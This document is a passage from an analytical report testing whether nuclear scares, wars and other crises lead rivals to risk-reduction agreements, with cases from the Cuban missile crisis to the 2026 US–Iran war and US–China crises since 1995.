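All four crises count as a yes under the loose rule and three under the strict one. This is weaker support for the catalyst thesis than it looks, because a date picked at random between 1961 and 1983 would also count as a yes under the loose rule about 89 per cent of the time. The United States and the Soviet Union signed agreements that meet the loose rule in 1963, 1967, 1968, 1971, 1972, 1973, 1974, 1976, 1979 and 1984. The only dates with no new agreement in the following three years fall between August 1963 and January 1964, in a few weeks of 1976, and between June 1979 and July 1981.

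If crises made no difference, four random dates would all be followed by an agreement within three years about 62 per cent of the time (0.89⁴, using the unrounded figure). If crises always led to an agreement within three years, the figure would be 100 per cent. Someone who began undecided between those two possibilities should therefore move from 50 per cent to about 62 per cent confidence that crises always lead to agreements. Even that is too high, because the calculation treats the four cases as independent, when Berlin and Cuba were followed by the same two agreements.

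In a chapter on historical case studies of nuclear risk, Bennett calls this the "small n" problem, where n is the number of cases. Ordinary statistical methods work poorly with so few cases, but he argues that case studies can still help because they rest on Bayesian logic, in which a piece of evidence matters to the extent that one explanation makes it more likely than another does. On that view, a single document, such as the American hotline proposal of December 1962, can be stronger evidence than the whole table.

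The 1973 alert has no such link to the 1974 agreements. Four months before the alert, the two governments had signed the Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War, which obliged them to consult urgently if a nuclear war seemed possible. The 1974 agreements continued talks that were well under way before the alert, and the alert did not end them.

### Able Archer and the missile treaty

People often connect Able Archer with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987. That treaty abolished all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres and let each country send inspectors to the other.

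During the Able Archer exercise in November 1983, NATO staff practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. Relations with the Soviet Union were already very poor. In September a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner with 269 people on board, and new American missiles were about to arrive in West Germany. Soviet commanders put aircraft in East Germany and Poland on alert. Leonard Perroots, an American general in Germany, noticed unusual activity and advised against raising the Western alert level in response. Historians still argue about how frightened Soviet leaders were.

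There is some evidence that the autumn's events affected Reagan. A week after the Able Archer exercise, he wrote in his diary that the Soviets were so afraid of an attack that he ought to reassure them, and in January 1984 he gave a conciliatory speech. But five days after the diary entry, the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks on intermediate-range missiles in Geneva because the new American missiles had started to arrive. Missile talks did not resume until March 1985, and the treaty came 49 months after the exercise. Reagan had also proposed the treaty's central idea, scrapping these missiles, in November 1981, before the scare.

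The two governments agreed to resume talks in January 1985, two months before Mikhail Gorbachev came to power, so he did not cause that. But his leadership explains what the talks achieved much better than a four-year-old exercise does. An encyclopedia article, *Arms Control*, contrasts him with Khrushchev, who often treated peaceful coexistence as a tool in the struggle against capitalism. Gorbachev argued that the two powers could only be secure together. He stopped Soviet underground tests from 1985 to 1987 without waiting for Washington to do the same, and he let American scientists bring seismic equipment close to Soviet test sites, which Khrushchev had found very hard to accept. This change in the Soviet position after a change of leader fits Bidgood's argument well.

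### Agreements that needed no scare

Some of the most important agreements came after years without an acute crisis between the superpowers. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in November 1969, seven years after the Cuban missile crisis, and produced two agreements in May 1972. One froze the number of land-based missile launchers and capped missiles on submarines. The other, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, limited defences against missiles. Each side had something to offer the other, because American officials worried about the growth of Soviet missile defences and Soviet officials worried about the American lead in offensive technology.

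*The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes three reasons to negotiate: to disarm, to make the balance more stable, and to gain an advantage. It argues that the Nixon administration pursued all three with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. That helps explain how the United States and the Soviet Union reached agreement without a recent crisis, since an official who had no interest in restraint could still support the treaty for the advantage he expected from it. The talks survived heavy American bombing of North Vietnam, a Soviet ally, in their final weeks.

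Rivals have also reached agreements when relations were poor. War on the Rocks argues that there has never been a perfect moment for arms control, and that governments should negotiate whenever both sides see a benefit in avoiding some costly or risky part of their competition. Governments therefore have little reason to wait for a crisis before negotiating, and a crisis would be only a weak reason to expect an agreement.

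### The crises that people forget

People remember crises partly because of what came after them, so a list of famous ones will tend to favour the catalyst thesis. The table reduces this bias a little by including the Berlin crisis and the 1973 alert, which few people associate with treaties. But all four are well-known episodes. Adding three that had less happy sequels changes the result:

- In May 1960 the U-2 affair wrecked a test-ban treaty that was nearly ready. The hotline agreement came 37 months later and misses the three-year limit by seven weeks.
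- In November 1979 a training program put a simulated Soviet missile attack onto live screens at the American air defence headquarters. Fighters took off, and Brezhnev later complained to President Carter about the danger. The next agreement was the hotline upgrade of 1984, more than four and a half years away.
- In the autumn of 2022 American officials feared that Russia might use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine. No new agreement followed, and New START then expired.

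Adding these three cases lowers the score from four out of four to four out of seven. The U-2 case also shows that the result can depend heavily on the cutoff. Choosing three different cases could change the score again, so the exact fraction means little, but the longer list rules out the claim that a nuclear scare reliably brings an agreement within three years.

The 2022 case suggests that scares can also fail to produce agreements because the public learns of them too late. According to the newsletter post *We know you are contemplating the use of tactical nuclear weapons*, the public never had a moment of reckoning because the confirmations came out one at a time over several years, including a remark by a CIA director, a book by the journalist Bob Woodward and an academic article. The post has an obvious interest in presenting its subject as neglected, but the sequence it describes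 is plausible. Officials knew of the danger at the time, while voters and legislators heard about it long after it had passed.

Some near misses never frighten the people who could sign an agreement. Chatham House's *Too Close for Comfort*, a study of cases of near nuclear use, stresses how much individual judgement mattered in incidents that arose from misunderstandings. If a duty officer correctly dismisses a false alarm, the president may not hear of it until the next morning, if at all. The table can't be corrected for such incidents because no one has a complete list of them.

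### Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine. Two days later, workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected unusually high radiation, and Moscow admitted the accident only after Sweden asked questions. On 26 September, two conventions opened for signature at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna, and the United States and the Soviet Union both signed that day.

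The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident requires a state to tell others at once about an accident that could spread dangerous radiation across borders. The state must say what happened, when and where, and pass on the information other countries need to protect themselves. The convention came into force on 27 October 1986. The Convention on Assistance, in force from February 1987, sets out how a country can ask for help. A government that is asked must promptly decide and say whether it can help, but it doesn't have to send anything.

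These duties are modest. The first convention creates a channel for reporting accidents but doesn't limit any state's reactors. Even in 1986, with fallout over half of Europe, governments kept the reporting of nuclear weapons accidents voluntary. An AI failure during a war would very likely involve military systems, and governments would have the same reasons to keep it secret.

Wilkinson and colleagues explain the speed by pointing to the IAEA, which gave the two blocs a place to negotiate, and to a threat to life that crossed borders and that nobody could ignore. The Soviet Union was already a member of the agency, which employed nuclear experts and treaty lawyers. The agency had also published voluntary guidelines on emergency assistance and on reporting accidents in 1984 and 1985, so its lawyers had existing texts to work from.

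Two other reactor accidents show that a frightening event is not enough to produce a binding agreement, even with the IAEA in place. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 frightened Americans and transformed their nuclear industry, but it released very little radiation and led to no treaty. The 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan had the same severity rating as Chernobyl, yet governments agreed only on a non-binding action plan. One reason may be that the 1986 conventions had already filled the most obvious gap in the rules.

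Chernobyl also had features that a wartime AI failure would probably lack. Other countries could detect the fallout themselves and trace it to its source, and nobody mistook the accident for an attack.

### A financial crash, a computer worm and a pandemic

Wilkinson and colleagues compare three later crises to find out when a shock leads to lasting rules. They look at how governments framed each crisis, who had the authority to act, whether institutions that could carry out decisions already existed, and whether the main players' incentives matched.

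The financial crisis of 2007–08 produced the most agreement. It wiped out more than $2 trillion in assets and hit all the major economies at once. The G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China, became the main forum for the response. Governments turned the Financial Stability Forum into a stronger Financial Stability Board. They also agreed on Basel III, which sets rules on how much capital banks must hold, and both American and Chinese authorities apply it. Experts understood how panic had spread from bank to bank, so governments did not have to argue for long about the cause. Poorer countries had little say in the new rules, although the crash had hurt them too.

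WannaCry was ransomware, a program that locks a computer's files and demands payment. In May 2017 it infected more than 200,000 computers in about 100 countries within a day and forced British hospitals to cancel operations. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. A security researcher stopped the spread by registering a web domain. Investigators later attributed the attack to a group linked to North Korea.

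The WannaCry attack did not lead to an agreement between rivals. Britain reorganised its cyber defences afterwards, but Wilkinson and colleagues concede that the attack led to very little international governance, because no international body had the authority or a plan ready. They credit it with clarifying that states should not attack services such as hospitals. That seems a small achievement, since UN experts had drawn up similar norms in 2015, two years before the attack.

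COVID-19 killed more than 7 million people by official counts, and estimates of excess deaths run from 19 million to 36 million. Governments still set their own policies. Sweden relied mostly on voluntary measures, while China confined whole cities. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared an emergency in January 2020 and issued plans, but it could not keep national responses coordinated.

Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that crises speed up the use of existing institutions and rarely create new ones from nothing. The contrast between the financial crisis and WannaCry supports this. COVID-19 fits less well, because the WHO was already more than seventy years old, had nearly every country as a member and administered binding rules on reporting outbreaks. The pandemic suggests that an institution can achieve less when its most powerful members are fighting over blame, as Washington and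 Beijing were. WHO members adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025, more than five years after the outbreak, but the United States, which had announced that it was leaving the organisation, took no part. Three cases are also too few to separate the effects of four factors.

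## What happened between enemies after they fought?

None of the Cold War crises turned into a war between American and Soviet forces. Enemies that did fight have usually first agreed to reduce the danger between them either within months or after decades. The quick agreements mostly separated armies that still faced each other. Agreements about a wider danger, such as nuclear missiles, took longer. India and Pakistan had promised to make such an agreement before they fought, and the fighting delayed it.

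### How long it took

The table counts the years from the end of the fighting to the first risk-reduction agreement, meaning a written agreement in which the two enemies set up a communication channel, promise each other restraint or limit their forces. It excludes the ceasefire or armistice itself, because otherwise every war that ended with a signed one would show a gap of zero years.

| War | End of the fighting | First risk-reduction agreement | Delay in years |
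|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt and Israel, 1973 | October 1973 | Separation of forces in Sinai, January 1974 | 0.2 |
| United States and Iran, 2026 | Ceasefire of April 2026, since broken | Memorandum of June 2026, expired in August | 0.2 |
| India and Pakistan, 1971 | December 1971 | Simla Agreement, July 1972 | 0.5 |
| India and Pakistan, 1999 (Kargil) | July 1999 | Hotline between the foreign ministries, June 2004 | 4.9 |
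| United States and China, Korea | July 1953 | Shanghai Communiqué, February 1972 | 18.6 |
| Soviet Union and China, 1969 | August 1969 | Guidelines for border troop cuts, April 1990 | 20.7 |
| India and China, 1962 | November 1962 | Agreement on keeping the border calm, September 1993 | 30.8 |
| India and Pakistan, 2025 | May 2025 | None by January 2026 | – |

These wars are well known, not a random sample, and some of the figures depend heavily on what counts as an agreement. The Shanghai Communiqué, for example, was a declaratory commitment by Washington and Beijing to settle disputes without force. If only channels and limits counted, the delay after Korea would be about 44 years. The figures also don't show what the governments would have done without a war, so it matters how close they were to an agreement before they fought.

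### The United States and China after Korea

In early 1950 Washington had not settled its policy towards the new Communist government in Beijing. President Truman said that January that he would not give military aid to the defeated Nationalists on Taiwan. Two days after North Korea invaded the South in June, he sent the Seventh Fleet into the Taiwan Strait. Chinese troops entered Korea in October. By the armistice of July 1953, the war had killed about 36,000 Americans and, by China's own count, nearly 200,000 Chinese soldiers. Historians disagree about whether the two governments would have come to terms in the early 1950s without the war, but the war made an agreement much less likely.

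After so many deaths, an American politician who proposed recognising Beijing risked looking like a traitor. Senator Joseph McCarthy and his allies were already blaming the State Department for the "loss" of China, and several of its China specialists were forced out, which left few people there who knew the country well and might have argued for talks. In China, the government celebrated the war as a victory over American aggression.

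Laws also prolonged the hostility. In December 1950 the United States banned exports to China and froze Chinese assets. Two months later the UN General Assembly called China an aggressor, and it then recommended an embargo on strategic goods. A president could impose such measures in days, but they stayed in place until a later president was willing to take the blame for lifting them. Nixon ended the American trade ban in 1971.

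The war also left the dispute over Korea unsettled and made the one over Taiwan worse. Military commanders signed the armistice, but a conference in Geneva in 1954 failed to turn it into a peace treaty, and Korea still has none. That December the United States signed a defence treaty with the Nationalist government on Taiwan. American and Chinese ambassadors met 136 times between 1955 and 1970, but their only formal agreement was an early one on letting civilians go home. Washington wanted Beijing to renounce force over Taiwan, and Beijing refused because it considered Taiwan its own territory.

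The Korean armistice even barred both sides from bringing in additional weapons, and inspectors from four neutral countries watched the ports of entry to check compliance. Each side accused the other of cheating. The American-led command ended the inspections in the South in 1956 and renounced the limit in 1957. American nuclear weapons arrived there in January 1958, but the ceasefire still held.

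### China's borders with India and the Soviet Union

In the autumn of 1962, China defeated India in a month-long war over their Himalayan border. It then declared a ceasefire on its own and withdrew from much of the ground it had taken. Because nobody had negotiated the ceasefire, diplomats had no commission or agreed line to build on. India's parliament had resolved to drive the Chinese out, however long it took, which made any compromise on territory look like surrender. Six Asian and African governments proposed terms for talks, but China did not accept them in full.

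India and China did not exchange ambassadors again until 1976. In 1993 they promised to respect the line their forces held, without giving up their claims to land beyond it. An agreement in 1996 added troop limits and a ban on opening fire within two kilometres of the line. Setting the territorial question aside made both agreements possible, much as leaving out underground tests had done for the test ban, but it also left the dispute unresolved. In June 2020 soldiers fought with clubs and stones in the Galwan valley, and 20 Indians and at least four Chinese died. The ban on opening fire may have prevented a worse clash.

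The Soviet Union and China fought in March 1969 over an island in the Ussuri river, and again that August in Central Asia. The fighting was closer to a series of border clashes than a war, but both countries had nuclear weapons. After the first clashes the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, tried to telephone the Chinese leaders, but a Chinese operator refused to connect him. In August a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how the United States would react to a Soviet strike on China's nuclear sites.

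The scare did get Moscow and Beijing talking. Kosygin met the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, at Beijing airport in September, and border talks opened in October. But the two governments soon disagreed about what the premiers had promised each other, and the talks went on for years without a treaty. The Soviet Union kept adding troops along the border. Relations recovered only after Mikhail Gorbachev made concessions in the late 1980s, and the guidelines on troop cuts followed in 1990. If the catalyst thesis were right, two frightened nuclear powers should have reached some agreement sooner.

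The clashes did far more to improve relations between China and the United States. Mao Zedong now had a more dangerous enemy than Washington, and Nixon saw a chance to gain a partner against Moscow. Nixon visited China in February 1972, two and a half years after the fighting. The two countries established full diplomatic relations in 1979, by which time the Soviet Union concerned them more than their grievances from the Korean War.

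### Washington and Moscow since 2022

The war in Ukraine is not in the table because American and Russian forces are not fighting each other, but it ended a verifiable limit on the two countries' warheads. New START capped each side at 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and allowed up to 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia blocked them from resuming in August 2022. Vladimir Putin suspended the treaty in February 2023, complaining that Western governments were asking to inspect Russia's bomber bases while helping Ukraine to attack them.

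Moscow promised to stay within New START's numerical limits anyway, and in September 2025 Putin offered to do so for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. Trump preferred a new treaty. New START expired on 5 February 2026, and no treaty has replaced it.

Communication channels have done better. A week after the invasion of Ukraine began, American and Russian commanders opened a telephone line to keep their forces apart. On the day New START expired, the US military announced that the two countries would resume high-level military talks.

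### Egypt and Israel, 1973 to 1979

On 6 October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel to recover land they had lost in 1967. Egyptian troops crossed the Suez Canal, which Israelis had thought almost impossible, but Israel then crossed it in the other direction and surrounded an Egyptian army. When the fighting stopped, each government could tell its public that its soldiers had achieved something. They reached peace in stages:

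1. In November 1973, after talks between generals in a tent on the road from Cairo to Suez, the two sides agreed to supply the trapped army and exchange prisoners.
2. In January 1974 Israel agreed to pull back from the canal. UN troops occupied a buffer zone, and each side accepted limits on its forces nearby. For Egypt the limit east of the canal was 7,000 men and 30 tanks.
3. In September 1975 Israel agreed to give up two mountain passes and an oilfield. American civilians staffed monitoring stations near the passes, and both governments promised not to use force against each other.
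4. In November 1977 the Egyptian president, Anwar Sadat, spoke in Israel's parliament.
5. In September 1978 Sadat and the Israeli prime minister, Menachem Begin, agreed on the outline of a treaty during thirteen days with President Carter at Camp David.
6. In March 1979 they signed the treaty. Israel returned the rest of Sinai over three years, and international observers monitored limits on troops there.

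Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, flew between Egypt and Israel to negotiate the first two Sinai agreements. The United States also provided aid, monitors and guarantees that neither enemy could have offered the other.

Egypt and Israel had also fought in 1948, 1956, 1967 and 1969–70, and none of those wars produced anything like this. After Israel's overwhelming victory in 1967, Arab governments publicly ruled out peace or negotiations, so the mixed result in 1973 probably helped. But Sadat was already interested in a deal before the war. In February 1971 he told a UN envoy that Egypt would make peace if Israel left the occupied land, and he offered to reopen the canal in return for a partial withdrawal. Israel felt secure and would not return to its old borders. The war seems to have changed Israeli and American views more than Sadat's.

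Syria fought the same war as Egypt and dealt with the same mediator. In May 1974 it accepted its own buffer zone and troop limits, which kept the front fairly quiet for decades, but it never signed a peace treaty. Its president, Hafez al-Assad, did not share Sadat's wish to leave the conflict and join the American side. That fits Bidgood's emphasis on what leaders already believed.

### India and Pakistan

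India won its December 1971 war with Pakistan outright, capturing more than 90,000 prisoners and helping East Pakistan become Bangladesh. Within seven months, the two governments met at Simla without a mediator and agreed to settle disputes peacefully and respect a new line dividing Kashmir. India had prisoners and territory to give back, and Pakistan's defeat had brought a new leader, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, to power.

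India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. The following February their prime ministers met in Lahore, where their officials signed a memorandum promising to give warning before ballistic missile tests and prompt notice of nuclear accidents. Pakistani soldiers were already secretly crossing the Line of Control in Kashmir, near Kargil. The fighting, from May to July 1999, killed more than 500 Indian soldiers and an uncertain number of Pakistanis. It ended after President Clinton pressed Pakistan to withdraw.

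Relations then got worse. Militants attacked India's parliament in December 2001, and India and Pakistan kept close to a million troops mobilised for ten months. American envoys helped defuse the standoff. Shelling in Kashmir stopped under a ceasefire in November 2003, and officials agreed in June 2004 to set up a secure line between the foreign ministries to reduce nuclear risks. The agreement on missile tests followed in October 2005, and the one on nuclear accidents in 2007.

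India and Pakistan fought at Kargil in 1999, nearly fought again and then agreed on safeguards. The two main safeguards were already in the Lahore memorandum, signed three months before the fighting began, and Kargil probably delayed them by several years. The case therefore looks like a success for the catalyst thesis only if the period before the war is left out. Even the hotline came a few weeks too late to meet a five-year limit counted from the first day of fighting.

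Pervez Musharraf, the general behind the Kargil operation, made the later agreements for Pakistan, having taken power in a coup in October 1999. Militants twice tried to kill him in December 2003, which gave him his own reason to fear groups that also attacked India. As a general, he was also better placed than a civilian to get the army to accept a deal.

In May 2025 India and Pakistan fought again for four days, with missiles, aircraft and drones, after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-controlled Kashmir. Senior officers arranged the ceasefire over a military hotline that had existed for decades. Trump claimed that he had mediated, which India denied. India had already suspended a 1960 treaty on sharing the waters of the Indus and did not restore it after the ceasefire. Both countries claimed victory, but by 1 January 2026, when they exchanged their annual lists of nuclear sites as a 1988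 agreement requires, they had not made a new agreement.

### The war between the United States and Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, three weeks into a new round of US–Iranian talks. The first strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran fired at Israel and at targets in Gulf states and closed the Strait of Hormuz, a vital route for oil exports. Pakistan helped broker a ceasefire on 8 April, and ten weeks later the US and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum to end the war.

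In a 14-paragraph initial deal, the United States and Iran declared a permanent end to military operations, according to Davenport's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (2026). Iran repeated its promise never to acquire nuclear weapons. The two sides also agreed in principle to at least dilute Iran's enriched uranium under the supervision of the International Atomic Energy Agency. They gave themselves 60 days to negotiate the rest, including how much uranium Iran could enrich in future. The deal also allowed Iran to sell oil immediately, which Associated Press' *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026) describes as a major American concession.

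In late June, mediators from Pakistan and Qatar announced a high-level committee and working groups on nuclear issues, sanctions, monitoring and disputes. But the ceasefire was already breaking down. The United States blamed Iran for drone attacks on two ships in the strait and retaliated. RFE/RL's *US, Iran Agree To Halt Attacks, Resume Negotiations, Official Says* reports an agreement to stop the attacks, but fighting resumed on 8 July. In Reuters's *Why has the Iran-US ceasefire memorandum frayed?* (2026), analysts say important parts of the wording were vague. The memorandum had reopened the strait without deciding who would run it, and CFR's *Trump's Iran Deal May Be Over* says Tehran's main aim was to control the strait. Israel, which was still fighting in Lebanon, said the agreement did not bind it.

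The 60 days ran out on 17 August. Davenport's *Trump Threatens Economic Warfare on Iran* (2026) reports that the negotiators had spent little of that time on nuclear questions. Two days later, Trump announced a campaign of "Economic Warfare". In September Iran set seven conditions for further talks. It has not published the full list, but officials have mentioned the release of frozen funds and an end to the American naval blockade. La Nouvelle Tribune's *L'Iran dit n'avoir « plus rien à discuter » avec les États-Unis* (2026) quotes Hassan Qashqavi, a parliamentary committee's spokesman, as saying on 15 November that there was nothing left to discuss. He also described leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a serious national demand. He does not speak for the government, and the foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, still saw a way to a settlement.

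The war's unpopularity has not forced a deal either. After the Republicans lost control of Congress on 3 November, Vice President JD Vance said, "The reason we lost is the war" (JNS, *Trump wants 'real deal' with Tehran that is 'acceptable to me'*, 2026). Vance had been trying to restart talks through messages to hardliners in Tehran. According to Pakistan Times' *Trump says Iran wants to end war*, Trump called off those contacts soon after Vance published his view of the election. As of about 21 November, smaller-scale fighting continued, and Trump was saying that a decision on new strikes could wait until 2027. Iran had discussed confidence-building measures with mediators, but no agreement was in force.

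The case is near the top of the table with a delay of 0.2 years, so a short delay is clearly a poor guide to whether an agreement will last. Fighting also made Iran's nuclear programme harder to inspect. After an earlier twelve-day war in June 2025, Iran suspended cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency and kept its inspectors away from the bombed sites. Any later limit on enrichment would have to be based on a less certain count of Iran's uranium and centrifuges.

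### What the research on rivalries found

In *War and Peace in International Rivalry*, Diehl and Goertz identify 1,166 rivalries since 1816. They classify 63 as enduring rivalries, which are long and dangerous, including those between the United States and the Soviet Union, India and Pakistan, and Israel and its neighbours.

In an earlier article, *The Initiation and Termination of Enduring Rivalries*, Goertz and Diehl (1995) used statistics to test whether such rivalries begin and end around the time of large political shocks. The shocks were world wars, civil wars, changes of territory, shifts in the balance of power and states gaining independence. They concluded that a shock was a "modest necessary condition" for a rivalry to start or end. World wars, civil wars and independence had the strongest effects.

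That result gives only limited support to the idea that a crisis would help, because a necessary condition may still fail to bring about the outcome. Such a condition is something without which the outcome does not happen or, in the modest version, rarely happens. Suppose shocks hit 50 rivalries, five of these then ended, and no rivalry ended without a shock. A shock would be strictly necessary, yet a rivalry would have only a 10 per cent chance of ending after one. The list of shocks also has no separate entry for a limited war between the rivals themselves. Enduring rivals fight such wars repeatedly, as Egypt and Israel did, and usually remain rivals.

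Later studies gave more weight to domestic politics. In *Integrating and testing models of rivalry duration* (1998), D. Scott Bennett tested the effects of shocks, security, domestic politics and the importance of the disputed issue in 63 enduring rivalries. He found that domestic politics and the importance of the issue helped to explain how long a rivalry lasted. *The politics of peace* (2015), an MIT doctoral thesis, covers more than 100 rivalries since the Second World War, of which 67 had ended. Rivalries were more than three times as likely to end when domestic conditions favoured it. Precise ratios deserve some caution, because published lists range from 34 to 290 rivalries depending on the definition.

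Rasler, Thompson and Ganguly studied fewer cases more closely in *How Rivalries End* (2013), comparing 32 attempts to calm rivalries in ten trouble spots to find what the successful ones had in common. In their theory, a shock has to unsettle old policies and make leaders revise what they expect from the enemy. It also helps if a leader is willing to push for a new policy, outsiders apply pressure, and the enemy answers concessions with its own. Rasler tested the theory on Israelis and Palestinians from 1979 to 1998 and found that shocks alone did not always change leaders' expectations, but that shocks combined with the other conditions made agreements more frequent.

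Egypt and Israel fit this theory well. The book, as listed with its opening chapter, *The Problem of Rivalry De-escalation and Termination*, splits its treatment of them at 1970, when Sadat succeeded Gamal Abdel Nasser. The 1973 war came after that change of leader. Pakistan in 2004 also fits, because its leader had new reasons to fear militants. But a theory with five conditions can be made to fit many cases. Ravi, in *Line of (No) Control*, asks whether conditions drawn from older conflicts still apply to India and Pakistan.

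### What makes a ceasefire last

Virginia Page Fortna asked a narrower question. In *Scraps of Paper?* (2003), she examined whether the terms of an agreement affect how long peace lasts after a war between states. She used hazard analysis, which estimates the chance that fighting resumes at each point in time, given that peace has held until then:

h(t) = P(war resumes in year t | peace until year t)

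Small differences in this hazard add up over the years. In an invented example, if the chance of renewed war is 10 per cent every year, peace lasts ten years about 35 per cent of the time. At 5 per cent a year, it lasts that long about 60 per cent of the time.

Fortna found that stronger agreements made peace last longer. Demilitarised zones, explicit guarantees by outsiders, peacekeepers and joint commissions for settling disputes were especially useful. These measures give each side more to lose by attacking, reduce uncertainty about the other side's intentions and help keep accidents from escalating into war. The main objection is that strong agreements may not be what causes peace, since enemies who already expect to stop fighting may be readier to sign them. Fortna therefore controlled for how decisive the victory was, how destructive the war had been and how strong the two sides were.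 Statistical controls can't fully capture what leaders privately wanted, but her result weakens the objection.

The Sinai agreements had a buffer zone, UN troops, American guarantees and joint bodies to handle complaints. The memorandum between Washington and Tehran collapsed within weeks. It had mediators and working groups but no peacekeepers or buffer zone, and a buffer zone is hard to create in a busy shipping lane.

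The Korean armistice created a demilitarised zone and a joint military commission, and it has lasted for more than 70 years. Yet the United States and China took nearly 19 years after it was signed to agree on a basic promise of restraint. Terms that stop two armies from fighting again do not by themselves make their governments willing to cooperate on anything else.

### What separated the quick cases from the slow ones

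The most popular explanation for the peace between Egypt and Israel is that their war ended in a stalemate both sides could present as acceptable, but this explanation fits the other cases badly. The Korean War and the 2025 fighting between India and Pakistan were also stalemates that both sides called successes, and neither led quickly to an agreement, while India's crushing victory in 1971 did. A stalemate may help when one government has been too confident to bargain, as Israel's was before 1973, but it doesn't give the two sides anything to trade.

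The presence of an outside mediator fits the pattern of quick agreements somewhat better. Egypt and Israel had one, as did the United States and Iran, while there was no effective mediator during the long silences after 1953 and 1969. Simla is an exception, a quick agreement reached without any mediator. The mediators also differed in power. Washington could pay Egypt and Israel and put its own people in Sinai. Pakistan and Qatar could host meetings and carry messages, but they could not compensate the United States or Iran for a concession or punish either for breaking a promise.

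Disputes are easier to settle when governments can divide what is in dispute. Israel could return Sinai one strip at a time and check Egypt's behaviour before giving up the next. Kashmir, Taiwan and control of Hormuz are much harder to divide. But whether land can be divided depends partly on politics. China and the Soviet Union quarrelled over small river islands for two decades, then split most of them fairly easily once they wanted better relations. India and China have still not settled their border, but they agreed on rules for it by setting their claims aside.

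A change of leader came before almost every agreement in the table. But nearly every country changes leaders in 20 or 30 years, so the timing has to be closer to count as evidence. Bhutto's arrival days after the defeat of 1971 counts, as does Gorbachev's change of policy towards China. Iran is a counterexample, because it got a new supreme leader during the war and the memorandum still failed. Mojtaba Khamenei, Ali Khamenei's son, allowed Iran to sign but said publicly that he had a "different view" of what the memorandum should contain.

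A common enemy best explains why the American–Chinese freeze ended. Both countries feared the Soviet Union, and their leaders could present the new relationship as a way to gain strength rather than as forgiveness for Korea. Fear of militants may have played a smaller part in easing relations between India and Pakistan after 2003. A shared danger can appear at any time. For the United States and China, it came from fighting between China and the Soviet Union, 16 years after the Korean armistice.

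## What followed earlier crises between the United States and China?

The United States and China have had at least five serious crises since 1995, and none of them led to fighting between their forces. Three agreements on military risk followed the first, the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96, but a general improvement in relations probably explains them better than the crisis does. After the other four, the two governments mostly worked on restoring contacts that one of them had cut.

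| Crisis | What stopped | What continued | Time until it resumed | New agreement on military risk within three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan Strait, June 1995 to March 1996 | Beijing recalled its ambassador and cancelled senior visits | Lower-level military visits, meetings of senior officials | About 5 months, but 18 for the defence minister's visit | Three, in 1998 |
| Belgrade embassy bombing, May 1999 | Beijing cut high-level military contacts and talks on arms control and human rights | Embassies | Nearly 9 months for military contacts | None |
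| Collision near Hainan, April 2001 | Washington cut most military contacts | Embassies, trade | 20 months for regular defence talks | None |
| Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, August 2022 | Beijing cancelled three sets of military talks and suspended five kinds of civilian cooperation | Embassies, meetings of presidents and defence ministers | 17 months for the first of the military talks | Statement on human control of nuclear weapons, 2024 |
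| Balloon, February 2023 | Washington put off a visit by its secretary of state, and Beijing refused a call from its defence secretary | Meetings of foreign-policy chiefs | 4½ months for the visit | The same statement |

In a 2024 statement, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement makes the last two crises, over Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan and the Chinese balloon, look more productive than they were, because it came out of talks about AI that neither crisis had started.

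### The Taiwan Strait crisis

In May 1995 Congress pressed the Clinton administration into giving Taiwan's president, Lee Teng-hui, a visa to speak at Cornell University. Beijing recalled its ambassador, cancelled a visit to Washington by its defence minister, Chi Haotian, and broke off talks on missile exports and nuclear energy. In July Chinese forces began firing missiles into the sea north of Taiwan.

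The break was short. Clinton met the Chinese president, Jiang Zemin, in New York that October. In November Joseph Nye, the scholar of nuclear learning and then an assistant secretary of defence, met Chi in Beijing. Asked what Washington would do if China attacked Taiwan, Nye answered "nobody knows", according to *U.S.-China Military Contacts* (Kan, 2014), a report for Congress.

The most dangerous weeks came in March 1996, before Taiwan's first democratic presidential election. On 7 March the US defence secretary, William Perry, warned a senior Chinese official that an attack would have "grave consequences". The next day China began a week of missile tests, firing four missiles into waters near two of Taiwan's main ports, and the United States sent two aircraft carriers.

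Many routine contacts continued regardless. On 9 March, while the tests were under way, the Pentagon's head of health affairs arrived in China for a visit of more than a week, and he and a Chinese general signed a memorandum on medical cooperation. One team of American geographers visited in April and another in May. Neither government seems to have considered cutting off all contact with the other, and their forces never fired on each other.

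Senior officers were visiting again by September. When Chi finally came to Washington that December, the Pentagon gave him a draft agreement on safety at sea. He and Perry also agreed to make the talks between their ministries regular, as Thayer (2012) records. Clinton and Jiang held a summit in October 1997, and the new agreements followed:

- In January 1998 the defence ministers signed a maritime consultation agreement, 22 months after the missile tests.
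- In May 1998 a direct telephone line between the presidents went into service.
- In June 1998 Clinton and Jiang announced that neither country would aim its long-range nuclear weapons at the other.

The first two of these were communication channels, and none was a verifiable limit. The maritime channel was weak. The *Agreement Between the Department of Defense of the United States of America* and China's Ministry of National Defense (1998) provides for an annual meeting of two or three days, working groups, and special meetings if both sides want one. Both have to approve the agenda. A side that can't take part need only say so in writing, and either can end the agreement with three months' notice. The agreement created no emergency line and set no rules for ships or aircraft, though it suggested some as topics for discussion.

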